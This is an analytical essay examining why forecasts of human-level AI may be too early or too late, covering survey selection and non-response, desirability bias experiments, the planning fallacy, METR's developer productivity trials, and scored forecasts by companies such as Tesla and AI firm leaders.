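Grace tried to use the shape of the forecast curves to distinguish three of the possible explanations for AGI researchers' earlier dates. If the planning fallacy were the cause, AGI researchers might cut every waiting time by the same fraction, such as half. If selection were the cause, their answers would look like the early part of the other AI researchers' answers. If expertise were the cause, they might avoid dates that informed people know to be wrong, or agree more closely with one another. The gap between the two groups grew from about five years among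 the soonest predictions to at least sixty among the latest.

That pattern fits all three explanations. Halving every waiting time takes 5 years off a ten-year forecast and 50 off a hundred-year one. Removing the later half of a distribution also moves the late end much more than the early end. In the worked example, the 5th percentile moves by six years and the 95th by 34. And if insiders know that the very late dates are wrong, they won't give those dates in their forecasts. Grace concluded that little could be inferred from the curves, which seems right with only 29 statements between the two groups.

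The large 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues allows a different test, though it was not designed for this purpose. If working in AI gradually taught people that human-level AI was near, the longest-serving researchers should give different dates from newcomers. Neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This fits the idea that people mostly bring their expectations with them, but the evidence is weak because the four groups by time in the field had only 36 to 65 people each, so only a large difference would have shown up.

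In the same survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than those from all other regions. Selection into the field can't easily explain this gap, because both groups had published at the same top venues.

A more recent gap is just as hard to interpret. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of surveyed staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. People who expect fast progress are presumably more likely to apply to an AI company, but staff also see more of the technology than the public does and have a stake in its success. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would settle some of this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that AI experts had underestimated progress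 over the previous 18 months, but by less than the public had. That would be unexpected if selection alone explained the experts' earlier dates.

### People who don't answer

Not everyone who enters a field makes forecasts. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, or too remote to date, has little to publish and little reason to answer a survey. Grace observes that people who make public predictions have shorter timelines than people surveyed more randomly, as we would expect if skeptics publish fewer forecasts.

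Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since its early decades and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, answered Müller and Bostrom's invitation with "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether others had stayed away for similar reasons, they picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy group and the top authors and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two top authors among them put the 50% date at about 2025, 25 years before their group's median. Müller and Bostrom therefore found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they warned against drawing confident conclusions from so few people. The 25 who still didn't answer may well have included the firmest sceptics.

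A survey's averages can also exclude sceptics who answered. Seven of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said there would never be a 50% chance of HLMI, and 28 said there would never be a 90% chance. The averages leave out these answers, so they somewhat overstate how much the group expected HLMI. Grace and colleagues handled the same problem by entering "never" as 100 million years.

Grace and colleagues also did much more than earlier surveyors to keep researchers' opinions from affecting who took part. They wrote to every author they could reach from six leading AI venues, paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They received responses from 15% of 18,459 working email addresses, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods cites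 a similarly sized 2025 survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate.

They then looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most of these traits had no significant association with the forecasts, so the imbalances should have had little effect on the results. Asia was again the exception. People there were 84% as likely to respond, and those educated there expected HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

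This check can detect a filter only if it correlates with gender, region, employer or seniority, so it can't distinguish a sceptic from a believer with the same job and number of citations. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised a similar objection, suggesting that researchers who weren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the timing of HLMI, which makes it unlikely that people with a strong interest in the subject filled the sample. But that figure can't show whether others stayed away because they thought the subject was silly. The invitation was vague enough to hide the questions about risk, but it still revealed that the survey was about AI's future.

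The effect of such refusals depends on how many there were. AI Impacts reports that a tiny informal poll put the share of non-respondents who declined because of their opinions at about 10%, a figure it considers too high. Suppose the figure is correct, all of these people expect HLMI later than the typical respondent, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The refusers would then make up about 8.5% of everyone contacted, and the true median would be at about the 55th percentile of the answers received, a small change. If half of the non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, the true median would be at about the 87th percentile, and the published date would be far too early. The case for the survey's accuracy therefore depends on opinion-based refusals being rare. That is plausible, but the informal poll is the only direct evidence on the question.

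Surveys that rely on volunteers can attract very different respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants in one such forecasting exercise as mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, whereas the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Neither group's forecast represents the views of the AI field as a whole.

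Social pressure can also make public forecasts more cautious than private ones. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about when computers might have conscious experience, asked experts to guess their own group's median answer to a question on timing. AI research and policy experts guessed 32% on average, but the actual median was 50%. The survey offers two possible explanations. People with short timelines may have been more willing to take part, or social and professional pressure may discourage people from voicing short timelines, making these views seem rarer than they are. In the second case, public statements would understate how soon experts privately expect such minds, and the usual correction for over-eager forecasters would widen the gap.

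A constant selection effect can't explain a change in forecasts over time. The date by which AI researchers saw a 50% chance of HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but in 2023 it dropped to 2047. The response rate was similar in 2022 (17%) and 2023 (15%), and researchers from the four newly added venues gave almost the same date as those from the original two. The 14 months between those surveys were also too short for many people to enter or leave the field. Selection could explain why AI researchers expect HLMI earlier than other people do, but something else must have moved their date by 13 years, most likely that year's rapid progress or the excitement about it. The shift seems to have continued in the 2024 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

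## Whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it sooner

AGI researchers may forecast early dates partly because they want AGI. Psychologists call this desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely or nearer because one wants it. Experimenters have found the effect hard to pin down, and whether it appears depends a good deal on what they ask people to state.

### What counts as desirability bias

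Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, define desirability bias as a causal effect of preferences on expectations. This is narrower than optimism, because people can overestimate the chance of a good outcome for reasons unrelated to wanting it, such as not knowing what makes them vulnerable to a disease. Similarly, an engineer who forecasts AGI too early because of a misleading benchmark result is too optimistic, whether or not the engineer wants AGI.

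Expectations can also shape preferences. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would a bandwagon effect, in which people come to support the candidate they think will win. What people knew about the candidates could also have influenced both their votes and their predictions. Similarly, someone who becomes convinced that AGI is coming may take a job in the field and grow to like the idea, so a survey showing that people who like AI expect AGI sooner would not establish whether the liking or the expectation came first.

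Wanting something can also make it more likely. A runner who badly wants to win trains harder and is right to expect a better result, so experimenters use outcomes that participants can't influence. The case of AI researchers is less clear, because effort and money from people who want AGI presumably bring it closer, and a forecaster who takes them into account isn't making a mistake.

### Card games and contests

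In the standard experiment, from 1951, a psychologist named Marks showed children pairs of card packs and told them what share of the cards had pictures, from 10% to 90%. Drawing a picture won the child a point with one pack and lost the child a point with the other. Before each draw, the child said whether they expected a picture. When only 10% of the cards had pictures, almost half of the children expected one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Francis Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller gap. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

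Krizan and Windschitl searched for every experiment that varied how much people wanted an outcome they couldn't control. They found 17 reports and pooled the results separately for each kind of answer participants had to give. They left out Marks's study because its effect was far larger than any other and its participants were children.

| What participants stated | Setting | Samples | Participants | Pooled effect of wanting the outcome |
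|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it would happen | Games of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| How likely it was | Games of chance | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations (none) |
| How likely it was | Contests and similar events | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations (small) |

The odds that people predicted an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it, so if 40% predict an outcome when they don't want it, about 60% predict it when they do. Offering money for accuracy or urging people to be accurate made little difference to this effect, though there were too few studies to rule out a moderate difference.

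People who stated probabilities for the same kinds of games showed no bias on average. Krizan and Windschitl suggest this is because someone who knows that half the cards in a deck are marked can simply answer 50%. The deck doesn't settle a yes-or-no prediction, so wanting the prize can influence the answer. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments that support a similar account, called biased guessing, in which people judge the chances realistically and then guess in favor of the outcome they want.

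Forecasts of AGI can be guesses at a single outcome or stated probabilities. "AGI by 2030" is a guess, and hopes could influence it even if the forecaster's sense of the odds were sound. A stated 30% chance of AGI by 2030 should be safer from this kind of bias, but forecasters can't calculate the right probability as they could for a card drawn from a known deck. The contests in the last row of the table are therefore a closer comparison, and their results are mixed, with a significant effect in only four of seven experiments.

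In two experiments, Paul Price put participants on arbitrary teams for a dart-throwing competition. Each person threw one dart while the others watched. Participants then rated their own team's players 3 to 10 percentage points more likely to win than the opposing team rated them. William Klein offered participants $15 if a particular competitor won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. The prize raised participants' estimates of a competitor's chances only if they had first heard that this competitor had won the opening trial. If that result generalises, hoping for AGI might affect people's forecasts most when they have seen an impressive demonstration.

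Other experiments found no consistent effect. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu promised participants a ticket for a $75 lottery either if the Dow Jones share index moved 20 points or more in a week or if it didn't. The prize had no effect on the probabilities they gave, perhaps because a $20 reward for the most accurate participant encouraged accuracy. Krizan and Windschitl paid participants if their teammate won a trivia contest. The participants were too optimistic about their teammate on easy topics such as fast food chains and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music, but showed no overall bias towards the side they wanted to win.

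### Football fans who kept hoping

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, suspected that small prizes were too weak to make people want an outcome as strongly as they do when it matters to them, so they studied National Football League fans, who already care a great deal about their teams. Before each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and the margin of that week's games. They could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, and each week's best forecaster won a $50 gift card. Of the 728 fans who took part, the analysis covered the 386 who completed at least 14 weekly surveys.

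These fans picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time, although those teams won only half their games. Their picks for their own team's games matched the results better as the season went on, but they were as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks.

Massey and colleagues tested in four ways whether desire caused the optimism. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, and still 16 points more likely after adjusting for the bookmakers' expected margin, the actual result, the team's quality and how well the fan knew it. Fans were also more optimistic about other teams they liked, and more optimistic about their favourite in weeks when they wanted a win more. Their optimism was greatest in games that bookmakers expected to be close. Fans picked their team about 70% of the time when it had an even chance, and about half the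 time when it had a 30% chance. The researchers didn't assign fans to teams at random, so the study isn't an experiment, but few other explanations would fit all four results.

Loyalty is another possible explanation, since fans might pick their team even if they expected it to lose. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is optimism real?*, offered fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of one game. Even for $50, fans of a team were much more likely than neutral fans to pick it. Optimism was also strong among fans whose answers to follow-up questions suggested they believed their predictions.

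The 70% figure is the share of picks, but fans' beliefs may favour their team much less strongly. A fan who gives their team a 52% chance in an even game will pick it every time, so a small shift in belief can produce a large shift in picks. But Massey and colleagues found the same optimism in the fans' predicted margins, which suggests that the fans were not just picking their team when a game seemed nearly even.

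Krizan and Windschitl argue that wishes should influence a judgment less when the person making it knows it will be proved right or wrong. Football fans learned the results every week, but someone who forecasts AGI for 2045 may wait decades and then argue about whether a system counts as AGI. If wishes have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous, as the close games suggest, AGI timelines should be unusually susceptible to them.

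### Expert panels

Delphi surveys make it possible to test for this bias in experts instead of students and fans. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) analysed six of them in *Desirability bias in foresight*. Panellists gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted, and lower ones to developments they didn't want, than to those they felt neutral about. The bias shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. Ecken and colleagues warn that it matters most when the panellists share a strong wish, presumably because each member then sees the same hope in the group's answers.

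Conformity may explain part of the decline across rounds, since panellists might drop a hopeful estimate simply to agree with everyone else. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, describe desirability bias as distorting panellists' first estimates and the bandwagon effect as arising when they see the group's answers.

Ecken and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how much the bias has shifted a panel's results. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes how the analyst adjusts panellists' probabilities after the survey, based on how desirable they rated each development. This assumes that panellists gave a development a higher probability because they wanted it. If they came to like it because they expected it, or if governments and companies tend to pursue what people want, the adjustment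 would remove accurate information along with the bias. Beiderbeck and colleagues found the procedure laborious and recommend simpler methods, such as correlating desirability with probability, which also can't show whether desire raised the probabilities.

Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, found no consistent desirability bias in a large Delphi survey that helped prepare Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. Participants estimated when each development would happen and voted for arguments that other participants could also see. They did not give earlier dates to developments with more votes for arguments calling them desirable. The dates were correlated with how feasible participants considered the developments.

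Ecken and colleagues looked at probabilities and Cuhls and colleagues at dates, but that probably doesn't fully explain why their results differ. In the card games, wishes affected single guesses more than probabilities, and a date seems closer to a single guess, so the bias should have been easier to find in the dates.

How the researchers measured desire may matter more. Ecken and colleagues had panellists' own ratings of how much they wanted each development, which an analyst can compare with the probability the same person gave. Cuhls and colleagues counted votes for arguments, and a participant who badly wanted a development may have voted for an argument about its cost. Comparing one development with another also mixes desire with difficulty. Suppose that wanting a development makes everyone's estimate three years earlier, but that the most desired developments, such as a cure for dementia,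 are also harder and would otherwise get dates five years later. Their dates would still be two years later than the rest, which would hide the bias.

### Whether people predict AI just before they die

The best-known claim about wishful thinking in AI forecasts is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people expect exciting technologies to arrive towards the end of their lives, in time to benefit from them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, coined the term in 2007, influenced by Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author Joel Garreau.

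AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to a survey in which Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Maes compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70. By Kelly's account the two matched for every person, but nobody kept the data.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the claim that people tend to predict human-level AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. They started with 95 published timelines and converted each into a single date, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. For 55 of these, they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy and compare the forecast date with the expected date of death. If the claim were true, most forecasts should fall close to the predictor's expected death, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of it. An earlier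 write-up, *AI timeline predictions*, had put 6 of 37 (16%) in that range.

Chance could explain those shares. If the forecasts had been spread evenly from 30 years before the predictor's expected death to 30 years after it, about 17% would have fallen within the same ten-year window. AI Impacts also tested the law by correlating predictors' ages with the number of years they expected to wait for AI. If people expected AI at the end of their lives, 30-year-olds would expect to wait about 40 years longer than 70-year-olds, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, practically zero.

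Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. Their lifespan test doesn't use that column.

Armstrong and Sotala found that about a third of the predictions they studied put AI 16 to 25 years away, a cluster unrelated to the predictors' ages. One explanation they discuss is that such a date makes the predictor's work seem relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong before the predictor's career ends. This motive is selfish, but it could tempt a forecaster who dreads AI as easily as one who wants it.

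The lifespan test is good evidence that the wish to see AI before dying doesn't skew forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence about other wishes. Someone who wants AGI for the medical advances it might bring presumably wants it as soon as possible, and the test would miss a forecaster who took ten years off a date for that reason. AI Impacts thinks the law is more plausible for technologies that might save the predictor's life directly, such as copying minds into computers, than for human-level AI.

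### Forecasters who dread what they expect

Desirability bias should make unwelcome events seem less likely, as it did for the panellists in Ecken's six surveys. People who dread AGI should therefore expect it later than the evidence suggests. Many of the people with the shortest timelines dread AGI, so wishful thinking can't explain their early dates. If the bias affects them at all, it makes their dates later.

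Fear might also lead people to forecast early dates. Krizan and Windschitl point out that desires can lower expectations as well as raise them, because people don't want to be badly disappointed. People who fear AGI might similarly prepare for the worst and expect it too soon. That would be a bias, but correcting it as enthusiasm would get the cause wrong. The same person can also dread some results of AGI and want others. A researcher who fears losing control of AI might still look forward to the science it could do, or hope to be proved right.

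Wishful thinking has more opportunity to affect the forecasts of the 68% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. To estimate the size of the effect roughly, suppose a group's unbiased view is that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within 15 years, and that its members' answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The pooled effect from the contests, 0.20 standard deviations, would raise the 40% to 46%. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived would move from about 20 years away to about 17.

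A shift of that size would account for about a fifth of the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI collection. Hopes for AGI may be much stronger than hopes for a $15 prize, so the true effect could be larger, but no experiment has tested hopes that strong. Wishes are a less plausible explanation for why AI researchers' median date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because the researchers would have had to start wanting AGI much more within 14 months.

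AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. A correlation would be informative, but it could also arise because people who expect AI soon have come to terms with it. Asking the same forecasters several times would help show whether their hopes change before their forecast dates do. A more decisive test would be an experiment that gave randomly chosen forecasters an attractive account of life after AGI, but no new information about how close it is.

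## Forecasts by people who work on, use or sell the technology

People who build AI systems, use them all day or sell them can influence the outcomes they forecast, unlike football fans and card players. Their involvement could shift their forecasts whether or not they like the technology. Builders tend to forecast from the steps they plan to take. Users go by how the tool feels to work with, and sellers can gain money or recruits by forecasting that advances will arrive soon.

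### Experts who rate themselves highly

Delphi surveys often ask panellists to rate their own knowledge of each topic, so a researcher can compare the self-described top experts with the rest of the panel. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) makes this comparison for two national technology surveys, Germany's from 1993 and Austria's from 1998. The more panellists claimed to know about a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Self-rated top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration.

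Tichy attributes the experts' optimism to their involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to make an innovation work in practice (realisation) and to get people to adopt it (diffusion). The pattern across topics fits this explanation. Optimism was stronger for organisational innovations, which depend on persuading people to work differently, and for the least pioneering innovations, where engineers have presumably solved the hardest technical problems and what remains is mostly adoption.

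But Tichy's comparison doesn't establish that the top experts were too optimistic. In 2002 the Austrian survey's fifteen-year horizon still had eleven years to run, so most of its forecasts couldn't yet be checked. That would have to be done years later, as *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) did for a British exercise. Most of the events that the large expert panel in Mullins's archive forecast in 1964 still hadn't happened when Mullins checked, which gives some reason to side with the less optimistic group.

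Confident people may also both claim more expertise and expect faster progress. Panellists may have had a practical motive for optimism too. Austria's science ministry commissioned the 1998 survey, according to the bulletin Forschungsforum (1998), and researchers whose field looked promising might have hoped for more public money. Tichy found that the insiders were especially optimistic about the chances of leading the market, a view the ministry would probably have welcomed.

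### How a reasonable plan produces an early date

The planning fallacy, which may also affect AGI researchers, is the most likely explanation for the builders' optimism. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term in 1979 and attributed the fallacy to people forecasting a project from its plan while ignoring how long similar projects took. In the best-known test, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, their average forecast was 49 days.

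A forecast can be too early even if every estimate behind it is sensible. Suppose a company must complete five steps in a row to launch a product, and each step usually takes one year but has a 20% chance of taking three. If the company adds up the most likely time for each step, it will forecast a launch in five years. But the chance that all five steps take one year is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the average total is 5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) = 7 years, so the forecast is two years too early on average.

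Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated completion times for their own tasks but not for other people's. The planning fallacy should therefore affect a company's forecast for its own next product more than a researcher's forecast of when anyone will build AGI, which is mostly about other people's work. Tichy's panellists were also forecasting whole fields, so the fallacy is at most part of the explanation for their forecasts. It also can't explain Todd's finding that AI experts recently expected too little progress, since underestimating delays would lead them to expect too much.

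### Developers who felt faster than they were

People who use AI daily can be wrong about whether it saves them time, even though they have evidence that outsiders lack. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

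The researchers also described the study to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts and asked them to forecast the result.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
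| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers had a fair idea which tasks would take longer. Their forecast times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed up or slow down their work, and many hours of using the tools barely changed their estimate.

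Screen recordings help to explain the lost time. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism probably contributed to the slowdown, because developers were free to ignore the AI tools but used them anyway.

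Involvement can't fully explain the mistaken forecasts, because the outside experts were further off than the developers doing the tasks. The experts expected AI to save much more time, although they could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. Earlier studies may have misled them. In one, AI helped programmers write a basic web server 56% faster, but that task is far simpler than repairing a project with over a million lines of code.

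Sixteen developers are too few to show how AI affected programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumed that the effect varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a repeat of the trial could plausibly find that tasks took anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, though the reanalysis put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. This uncertainty matters less when comparing the developers' own estimate with the measured result, because both describe the same people and tasks. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so even its lower end is far from the 20% saving that the developers reported.

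### What has changed since early 2025

AI tools have become much stronger, so the 19% slowdown is not a reliable guide to their current effect. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

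METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. One developer from the first trial was torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the keenest users, which made AI look less useful than it was, whereas surveys of AI researchers may miss sceptics.

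A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains AI models, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

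People's own estimates of how much AI helps them have grown too. METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR had expected a gap like this because AI makes it easy to do things that are not worth much, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project.

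These numbers may well be too high. The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was running then, found a slowdown, though it studied different people and used a different measure. Heavier users reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial and corrected for it, or overcorrected. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more to at least two questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating the gain.

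AI companies also use self-reports to assess how fast their research is speeding up. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find it very hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Overestimating today's AI tools may not shorten a timeline by much. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will transform research once it makes researchers ten times as productive, and that this multiplier grows by 50% a year. One thinks it is 2 today and the other thinks it is 1.2. The first expects it to reach ten in about 4.0 years and the second in about 5.2. If 1.2 is correct, the first forecaster has overestimated the current multiplier by about two thirds, but the predicted date is only about 15 months too early. The error in the date would be larger if the first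 forecaster also overestimated the growth rate.

### Why a company might publish an early date

The date a company announces may not be the one its managers expect. An early date can attract investors, recruits and press coverage, and a company that gives a more cautious date than its rivals may lose them. Managers may also announce a target they expect to miss in order to hurry their engineers.

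Sociologists who study expectations in science and technology, such as Harro van Lente and Mads Borup, argue that forecasts help bring about technologies. A promise attracts money and people, and once others have planned around it, engineers are under pressure to keep it. A common example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers planned their investments around the law, which helped it stay true.

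A forecast can therefore be both too early and useful to the forecaster. Suppose a product would arrive in 2035 without much investment. A company announces it for 2028, raises a lot of money and finishes it in 2031. The forecast was three years too early, but the announcement helped bring the product forward by four years. An investor who wants to know when the product will arrive should still discount the company's date.

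### Cultured meat and driverless cars

Cultured meat, grown from animal cells, has one of the few scored records consisting mostly of sellers' forecasts. Dullaghan's *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* collected 273 public predictions, mainly by companies and a handful of researchers. Of the 84 that could be scored in 2021, nine were right and 75 wrong. A January 2022 update to the forum version raised the totals to ten right and 80 wrong, and all the wrong predictions overestimated how much cultured meat would be on sale. The 11% success rate is far below the third to a half typical of the older archives.

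The nine successes in the original count were not very impressive. Three were forecasts that a product was "at least" some number of years away, and a fourth was Eat Just's announcement that it would start selling chicken nuggets that same week. The company sold its first nuggets at a Singapore restaurant in December 2020, at a loss.

Dullaghan doesn't score companies and other forecasters separately, but the post lists all nine successes and a random sample of nine misses. People at companies made five of the successes and seven of the misses, and scientists and nonprofit groups made the rest. These samples are too small to show that the companies did worse. The record also overrepresents predictions with early dates, because a company's prediction of supermarket sales by 2030 could not yet have failed.

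In the forum discussion, a former cultured-meat scientist blamed technical problems that were harder than most people knew or wanted to admit. Another reader suspected wishful thinking, since many people in the field regard factory farming as a moral catastrophe. A third noted that companies had good reasons to sound optimistic and weren't trying to win forecasting contests. The futurist Anders Sandberg suggested that pessimists had not made predictions. The record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the pandemic may have delayed some products that were due in 2020 or later.

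A broader group of forecasters was more cautious. Tiberius, Borning and Seeler (2019) reported in *Setting the table for meat consumers* that participants in an international Delphi survey doubted that cultured meat producers would overcome the problems of cost, mass production and consumer acceptance by 2027. Regulators had approved at least eight products by 2025, according to Seinkmane (2025) in *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, which is progress but still far from mass production.

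Pessimistic forecasts can also help make themselves true if they reduce funding for a technology. The paper Seinkmane was reviewing, a 2022 forecast by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, predicted limited cultured meat production through 2050. In *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, Manheim (2025) found the method sound but criticised the pessimistic framing, partly because it might lead to funding being cut too soon.

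Elon Musk, whose company Tesla sells the cars, has repeatedly forecast driverless Teslas too early. In December 2015 he expected fully autonomous cars in about two years. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small fleet in one part of Austin and an employee in each car. The 2015 forecast was at least seven years too early, and the 2019 forecast at least five. Each time Musk expected success within one or two years, so the earlier misses apparently did little to lengthen his estimates.

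Google's record in the same field was better. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. Tesla had been selling a "Full Self-Driving" option since 2016, so it made money from customers who believed its dates, while Google had no car to sell when Brin made his forecast. The contrast suggests that sales pressure affects forecasts, but the companies also chose different technology.

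### What the heads of AI companies forecast

AI company heads have also given short deadlines, and some of these have now passed.

| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed, if it means smarter at everything |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025: first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents arrived; their effect on output is less clear |
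| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Late at most; AI writes most code at leading AI companies, but the 90% was far off in software generally in early 2026 |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that can work out novel insights likely to arrive | End of 2026 | Met; AI systems have proved long-open mathematical conjectures |

Amodei's forecast is hard to score because he didn't specify whose code he meant. AI companies use more advanced tools than everyone else, so the forecast was much closer to the truth inside those companies than outside them. METR estimated in its February update that Anthropic's coding tool had written about 4% of public contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That figure leaves out rival tools and AI-written code that people submitted under their own names, but these would have had to account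 for a very large share to bring the total to 90%. Amodei also said that AI might write essentially all code within twelve months, by March 2026, which was too early for the same reason.

Even if a forecast about code is correct, we can infer little from it about the economy. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a study in which developers using AI wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more new software. Tichy's experts underestimated this gap between realisation and diffusion. The gap is also relevant to Altman's forecast about agents, because developers adopted agents widely in 2025 without a matching rise in finished products.

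Stronger models have not fully closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities. This is some evidence against Musk's forecast, though a system can fall short on an organisation's everyday work and still do mathematics that no employee could.

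These errors look small next to Tesla's. One forecast came true on time, and those that were too early mostly missed by months or because of how a term was defined. It would therefore be too harsh to assume that AI company heads are right only 11% of the time, the success rate for cultured-meat forecasts. But four forecasts are a small sample, and people choose which ones to repeat. Anthropic's larger forecast is still open. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and carry out long tasks on its own by late 2026 or early 2027.

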